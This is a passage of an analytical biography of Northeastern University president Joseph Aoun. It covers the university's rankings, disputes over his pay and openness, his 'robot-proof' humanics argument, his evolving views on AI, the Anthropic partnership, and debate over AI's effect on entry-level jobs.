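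Aoun told Boston Magazine that "the focus on the ranking is not a strategy" because there are thousands of rankings. But Ahmed Abdelal, who had been provost under both presidents, said they shared the goal of rising in the national ranking. When Kutner returned to the subject in The Boston Globe in 2019, the university replied through News@Northeastern that N.U.in existed to stagger enrolment, and that the average SAT score of students admitted to it was above 1400. That score does not rebut the charge, because the average for Northeastern as a whole was 1469, so N.U.in students could score well above 1400 and still have lowered it. The university's account of its motive is more convincing, since with 62,000 applicants for 2,800 places it had a good reason to spread out arrivals.

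Under Aoun, Northeastern climbed from 98th to 42nd in the U.S. News ranking by September 2014, slightly faster than under Freeland. It dropped out of the top 50 in 2023, when the magazine gave more weight to graduation rates, debt and later earnings. Northeastern University's *Northeastern Rankings Update* objects to the magazine's use of data that did not come from the universities. Boston College reports that Northeastern ranked 54th in a later edition. Because a university's rank depends on the formula, both the climb and the drop are weak evidence of how Northeastern's quality changed.

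Graduation rates are better evidence. Between 2006 and 2019, the share of students who graduated within six years rose from 60% to 87%, and the share who returned for a second year rose from 86% to 97%. Some of the credit belongs to Freeland. The 2006 graduation rate is for students who entered in 2000, so the later increase includes students who enrolled in his last years, lived in his new dormitories, and graduated under Aoun. Northeastern was also admitting students with much higher test scores, who are more likely to graduate anywhere.

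Aoun's claim to credit for Northeastern's changes is strongest where he departed from the plans of his predecessor, Freeland. Freeland had wanted a national research university in Boston, and much of the rise in selectivity continued what he had started. The network of campuses and the Roux Institute were Aoun's projects, and most of the growth in research came well after Freeland left.

### Disputes over pay and openness

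Aoun's total compensation last year was just over $3 million, including a base salary of $2.22 million, which made him the highest-paid college president in Massachusetts. In 2020 he gave 20% of his salary, about $290,000, to COVID research and student relief. That implies a salary of about $1.45 million, so his base pay has risen by roughly half in five years. When The Huntington News asked why the job was worth $3 million, he replied that the board sets his pay, "so it's not a question of worth". He added that he still gives back a substantial part of his salary each year, but didn't give a figure. D'Amore said many trustees think Aoun should earn more, given how much value he has created. But D'Amore used to chair the board that sets the salary, and the business school is named after him.

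Others object that Aoun has become hard to reach. He used to write to the university often, but Northeastern's page for the president lists only three campus messages since the start of 2024, the latest from February 2025. In March 2026, 28 people testified at a Boston City Council hearing about a lack of transparency at local universities, especially Northeastern. Aoun was invited but did not attend. He told The Huntington News that the university continues to "communicate constantly" and that he meets students every day by walking around campus. Those conversations don't give students or staff a public account of his decisions. The student government was still asking for a meeting in September.

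Shortly after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Northeastern replaced the language on diversity, equity and inclusion on its websites with language about "belonging". More than 430 people joined a faculty senate meeting that month. In February, Aoun sent a message that acknowledged anxiety about changes in public policy and said Northeastern was "well-positioned for the future", but did not mention Trump. In March, more than 200 members of the university signed a letter asking him to publicly condemn Trump's executive orders. Aoun says he decides when to speak on national or international affairs by first considering Northeastern's global campus network.

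In spring 2024 Northeastern arrested 98 protesters at a pro-Palestinian encampment. Aoun has since said that academic freedom is essential and that he is "very much in favor" of vigorous debate, provided people do not vilify each other. This general principle does not explain why the university chose arrests. On its *Northeastern University* page, the free-speech organisation FIRE ranks the university 253rd of 257 institutions for 2026 and gives it an F. Six of the score's twelve components measure how students feel about speech on campus, so the score reflects student opinion as well as the university's rules.

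The most recent dispute concerns the provost, who runs the university's academic side. Beth Winkelstein came from the University of Pennsylvania in August 2025 and left within a year. Evangelist (2026) reported in *Aoun announces Tom Sheahan as interim provost following Winkelstein's departure* that Aoun named Sheahan on June 1, 2026, five days after The Huntington News broke the story. Sheahan is to serve for two years. Aoun called the departure a question of "fit" on both sides and said he had no concerns about keeping provosts. Winkelstein's predecessor stayed for five years, so her short tenure alone does not show a pattern. Aoun, now 73, has set no date for leaving.

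## How did a linguist and university president come to write about AI?

Aoun had been president of Northeastern for more than nine years before he published an essay on automation. Northeastern's *Published Writings*, a list of his articles that starts in 2009, has no title about robots or AI before January 2016. The early articles deal with budget cuts, study abroad, veterans and student entrepreneurs. One from 2011 is titled "A clear path to a post-collegiate job".

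Work experience was already a regular theme for Aoun. In July 2010, when the Department of Labor was cracking down on illegally unpaid internships, he worried that the cost would discourage employers from taking students. He wanted colleges to police internships by requiring employers to supply detailed job descriptions and state what students would learn. The American Prospect (2010) replied that many colleges already did this and students still ended up with mundane tasks.

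In April 2015 Aoun took up the divide between the liberal arts and the "applied disciplines". In *A Complete Education* (2015), he argued that the liberal arts and experience outside the classroom belong together. In his view, students who get both learn to think creatively, communicate well, cope with ambiguity and apply what they know in unexpected situations, and they also become eager to study further.

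Nine months later, Aoun recommended much the same list for a new reason, as a defence against machines. In January 2016 The Chronicle of Higher Education published his "Robot-Proof: How Colleges Can Keep People Relevant in the Workplace". According to The Huntington News, he argued there that the robot age would be an opportunity if colleges stopped concentrating on transferring knowledge and taught students to generate original ideas. "Hybrid Jobs Call for Hybrid Education" followed in April. Hybrid jobs need a mix of the liberal arts and specific skills such as business analytics, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Colleges Need to Rethink Their Market* (2020). In October he wrote about higher education "for the AI age" in The Washington Post.

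### The case for humanics

Aoun's book *Robot-Proof* came out in August 2017, and he summarized its argument in *Time* the next month. He cited studies by Oxford University, McKinsey and PricewaterhouseCoopers forecasting that smart machines could replace up to half of current jobs within 20 years. He argued that universities should therefore prepare people for the jobs only humans can do, using a curriculum he calls humanics. It combines technological literacy (how machines work), data literacy (how to make sense of the information they produce) and human literacy, which includes teamwork, ethics, creativity and the ability to work across cultures.

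Aoun doesn't think students can learn all this in a classroom. In Times Higher Education's *Robot-proof?* (2018), he says someone could study empathy for months without becoming empathetic, because becoming empathetic takes practice. His example in Time is an engineering student who studies circuit design and then does an internship at Waymo, Google's self-driving car project. He also argues that a degree no longer lasts a lifetime, because machines keep improving. In *How to ‘robot-proof’ students for the age of AI* (2017), he proposes that universities teach working adults in short modules, often at their workplaces.

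Aoun was careless with the job forecasts. In Time, he said jobs "could be replaced." Community College Daily's *Colleges should educate students to be ‘robot proof’* (2018) reports that he told community college leaders the following spring that jobs "are going to disappear." The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because employers don't always automate a job as soon as they can. Aoun himself also expects new jobs to appear.

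*Automation and an Uncertain Future*, a review in EDUCAUSE Review, says humanics would work better as a supplement to existing education than as a replacement for it. That seems fair, since liberal arts colleges already say they teach much of human literacy. A deeper objection is that an argument based on jobs gives little idea of what education is for apart from work. Aoun did write in Time that universities should help people build "successful and fulfilling lives", but the three literacies are mostly a list of what will keep them employable.

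### Why he turned to automation

At a launch event for the book, Aoun said that Northeastern's experience with co-op, which combines study with work, had inspired it, according to Northeastern Global News' *President Aoun underscores higher ed’s obligation to help students become ‘robot-proof’*. Employers also influenced him. He told CTA, the trade association behind the CES technology show, that recruiters wanted people who understood technology but could also be creative and lead, and that coding wouldn't be enough if everyone could do it.

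Northeastern's co-op programme explains the content of Aoun's recommendations better than their timing, because it was already more than a century old when he made them. The university's planning may explain the timing. Its academic plan, Northeastern 2025, anticipated large effects from AI. Northeastern Global News' *AI compels us to nurture our uniquely human qualities, says President Aoun* (2026) dates that plan to 2015, shortly before the first essay.

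There is also good evidence that Aoun wanted to justify universities to a sceptical public. He did so before he wrote about AI, in articles such as "The costs of cutting higher ed" (2010). By 2025 he had connected the two subjects. On a panel with the presidents of Harvard and Williams College, he said that only 30% of Americans trusted higher education. He described a post-war bargain in which universities received research money, student aid and nonprofit status in return for educating citizens and advancing knowledge. He said this bargain was fraying and that AI made rebuilding it urgent (Northeastern Global News, *Northeastern, Harvard and Williams presidents discuss higher ed at a critical moment*, 2025). He proposed that universities serve people throughout their lives.

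Northeastern already sells most of what Aoun recommends. He wrote in Time that lifelong learning would probably require a network of campuses, which Northeastern was already building. His advice may still be good, but he had reasons to give it however AI developed.

The case that linguistics led him to write about AI is more speculative. In the 2018 interview, Aoun said that the ability to carry knowledge from one context to another will always separate humans from machines, and that people can handle "an infinity of contexts". This sounds like Chomsky's point that a speaker knows an unlimited number of sentences. But Aoun does not make the connection there, so it is only an inference. The comparison is also imperfect, because Chomsky explained that knowledge by rules, and a machine can follow rules.

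### The second edition and the limits of AI

By the time MIT Press released the second edition in August 2024, chatbots could write stories and produce pictures on request, which was awkward for a book that had told students to rely on their creativity. Aoun kept humanics and the three literacies but put more weight on experience. He told an audience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that large language models were the big change since 2017 and were turning knowledge into a commodity. Universities should rethink their mission around experience because it is not becoming a commodity, he says in Northeastern Global News' *‘Knowledge is becoming a commodity, experience is not.’*.

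At the same event he said that these models worked "by brute force" and had no common sense, logic or understanding of context. He had told that year's graduates that AI "simply cannot think across different contexts", according to Northeastern Global News' *President Joseph E. Aoun tells Northeastern graduates* (2024). In *President Aoun 2025 Commencement Address*, Aoun (2025) said that AI could only summarize, replicate and reassemble existing ideas and images, and could not have arrived at a new theory of space and time by daydreaming, as Einstein did.

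These claims have not held up well. In *President Aoun 2026 Commencement Address*, Aoun (2026) acknowledged that AI can write code, analyze data, draft contracts and summarize research faster than any human. These tasks belong to four quite different contexts. In October, Northeastern Global News' *AI is solving math problems that stumped humans. What comes next?* (2026) reported that AI tools were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Solving them requires logic, and the tools could not have reassembled proofs that did not yet exist.

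In the 2026 speech, Aoun still said that AI cannot imagine what does not exist or devise a theory that changes our view of the universe. The mathematics does not refute him, because solving a known problem is different from inventing relativity. But very few graduates will invent a theory like that either, and even if AI never does, most of them will be competing with it at more ordinary work.

His point about curiosity is also weak. He told the 2025 graduates that programmers have to give AI systems an "exploration bonus", a reward for trying new things, while humans "evolved to wander". But evolution presumably gave people their own reward for exploring.

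Aoun is more convincing about trust. He said in 2026 that technology doesn't scale trust, and that friends can know without a word that they have each other's support. People may still want this kind of trust from other people however capable machines become, so his argument doesn't depend on a technical limit that the next model might remove.

### From tool to entity

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, The Chronicle of Higher Education asked Aoun about regulation and a proposed six-month pause in AI development. "I would not start with the regulations," he said, adding that nobody can slow down an innovation. He compared calls to ban ChatGPT with professors telling students in the early days of the internet not to use the internet for essays. Northeastern Global News' *‘We are a center of experimentation and innovation.’* reports that he found much of the talk about a pause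 overblown, though he saw a need for serious thought about safety.

The comparison with the internet works for the classroom but does not address the concerns of people who wanted a pause. Some of them feared that developers would build a superhuman intelligence that did not do what humans wanted, and letting students use a chatbot has little bearing on that risk.

Aoun focused more on foresight in his July 2024 essay for The Chronicle. He asked readers to imagine that people at the start of the car era had planned for carbon emissions and built roads that did less damage to neighbourhoods. He wrote that there was still time to plan this way for AI, and that colleges were the right institutions to draw up the plan because they were "honest brokers", less subject to competition and the profit motive. Northeastern is an odd example of such an institution, given its long pursuit of rankings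 and its profitable satellite campuses.

That autumn, he said he did not believe the singularity, a theoretical point at which technology becomes uncontrollable, was only ten years away. His language had changed by October 2025, when he said in Toronto that higher education's value lay in raising questions about the balance between "human agency and AI agency", according to Northeastern Global News' *President Aoun outlines roadmap for higher ed in the age of AI*. The next month he contributed to *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), a forum in The Chronicle by Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, where he distinguished AI as a technology, which people use, from AI as an entity, which can choose and act.

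At a Northeastern summit in London in June 2026, Aoun described AI as the first human creation that can make its own decisions and "define its own journey". He noted that researchers in Silicon Valley are trying to build a superintelligence better than humans at everything, and said that AI might displace people as well as assist them. He therefore wanted to reassert "human centrality", meaning that people and their communities should set the goals. In his commencement speech a month earlier, he had said that AI had no vision of a different future. That fits poorly with his claim that AI can define its own journey, which would require at least some idea of where it might go.

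Aoun made human centrality the basis of Northeastern's next academic plan in "Advancing Human Centrality", a letter to faculty and staff dated August 26, 2026 in the university's *Messages and Writings*. He calls AI "inorganic, agentic, autonomous" and a "fourth world" that acts on the physical, natural and social worlds universities already study. He also mentions strained public confidence and college closures, and predicts that Northeastern will be the university that keeps human beings at the centre.

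In London and in the letter, Aoun warns that people may lose their central role. He does not discuss how anyone would keep control of a superintelligent system, or whether companies should test or limit such systems before releasing them. His practical proposals are about education. In London, for instance, he suggested giving students essays written by ChatGPT and Gemini and asking them to find the gaps and invented facts. It is a good exercise, but it will get harder as the models make fewer mistakes.

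### AI at Northeastern

In 2019, Northeastern committed $50 million to an Institute for Experiential AI, which works on systems that help people and AI collaborate. The university also offers a master's route into AI and computer science for graduates in other fields. In 2023, the provost's office told staff to encourage students to use AI "to think with them, not for them", but let professors set the rules for their own courses.

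The largest step came in April 2025, when Northeastern became the first university design partner of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) promised access for 50,000 students, faculty and staff on 13 campuses. The numbers in Axios' *Northeastern University joins AI-higher ed experiment* (2025) add up to about 57,000. The package includes a "learning mode", in which Claude asks students how they would approach a problem and what evidence they have, instead of giving the answer. This suits Aoun's approach if students choose to use it.

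Anthropic also wrote that Northeastern was the first American university to build an entire academic plan around AI, and called *Robot-Proof* "the definitive book" on its subject. Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern and Anthropic to lead in responsible AI innovation in higher education* contains nearly identical sentences, so Anthropic's praise is not an independent judgement. Neither announcement gives a price or explains how the partners will find out whether students learn more.

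Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to this kind of embrace of AI. In the same Chronicle forum as Aoun, she called chatbots "antithetical to learning" and accused university administrators of "singing the companies' advertising jingles". She said that the sales talk came from companies desperate to recover their investments, not from any scientific breakthrough. AI's recent results in mathematics count against her claim that no breakthrough was behind it. Her worry about commercial pressure still applies to Northeastern, which is helping to develop a product that its partner sells to other universities. Bender's position shows that training in linguistics does not lead naturally to Aoun's view.

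Some people at Northeastern may share her doubts. The university's college of social sciences and humanities has posted The Boston Globe's *To prepare students for an AI world* (2025), an essay arguing that colleges should give students a break from AI. It opens with an example from Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, in which a student stuck on *The Great Gatsby* asks a chatbot playing Gatsby why he keeps staring at the green light. The student may get a good answer, but the assignment was meant to have the student work one out.

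### The dispute over entry-level jobs

Aoun took the opposite view in the same newspaper on February 10, 2026, in "Students are AI natives. Why aren't their colleges?" He urged colleges to build AI into their courses and offer more experiential learning, partly because AI would replace many of the entry-level jobs graduates usually take. Another reason, according to Cooper (2026) in *Aoun urges higher education institutions to embrace AI in Boston Globe op-ed*, was that unemployment among college graduates was 1.4 percentage points higher than among all workers. That figure must refer to recent graduates, because American graduates as a whole have lower unemployment than other workers. It doesn't show that AI is the cause.

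He had put it more strongly on the 2025 panel, where he said that first jobs "are disappearing". Austin Grippo, a Northeastern graduate who leads AI strategy at the software company Salesforce, disagreed with this prediction at the London summit, saying that companies value young talent too much for it to come true. But he gave no figures showing that companies are hiring young people.

Research from 2026 partly supports Aoun. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*,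 2026). AI may well be reducing young people's employment in some occupations, but it is too early to say that first jobs in general are disappearing.

If junior jobs are disappearing, co-op is in trouble too, because most placements are junior jobs. An employer that no longer needs graduates for routine work has little reason to take on students for it. Northeastern's placement total for 2025 suggests that many employers still wanted students, though placements could have fallen in the fields most exposed to AI.
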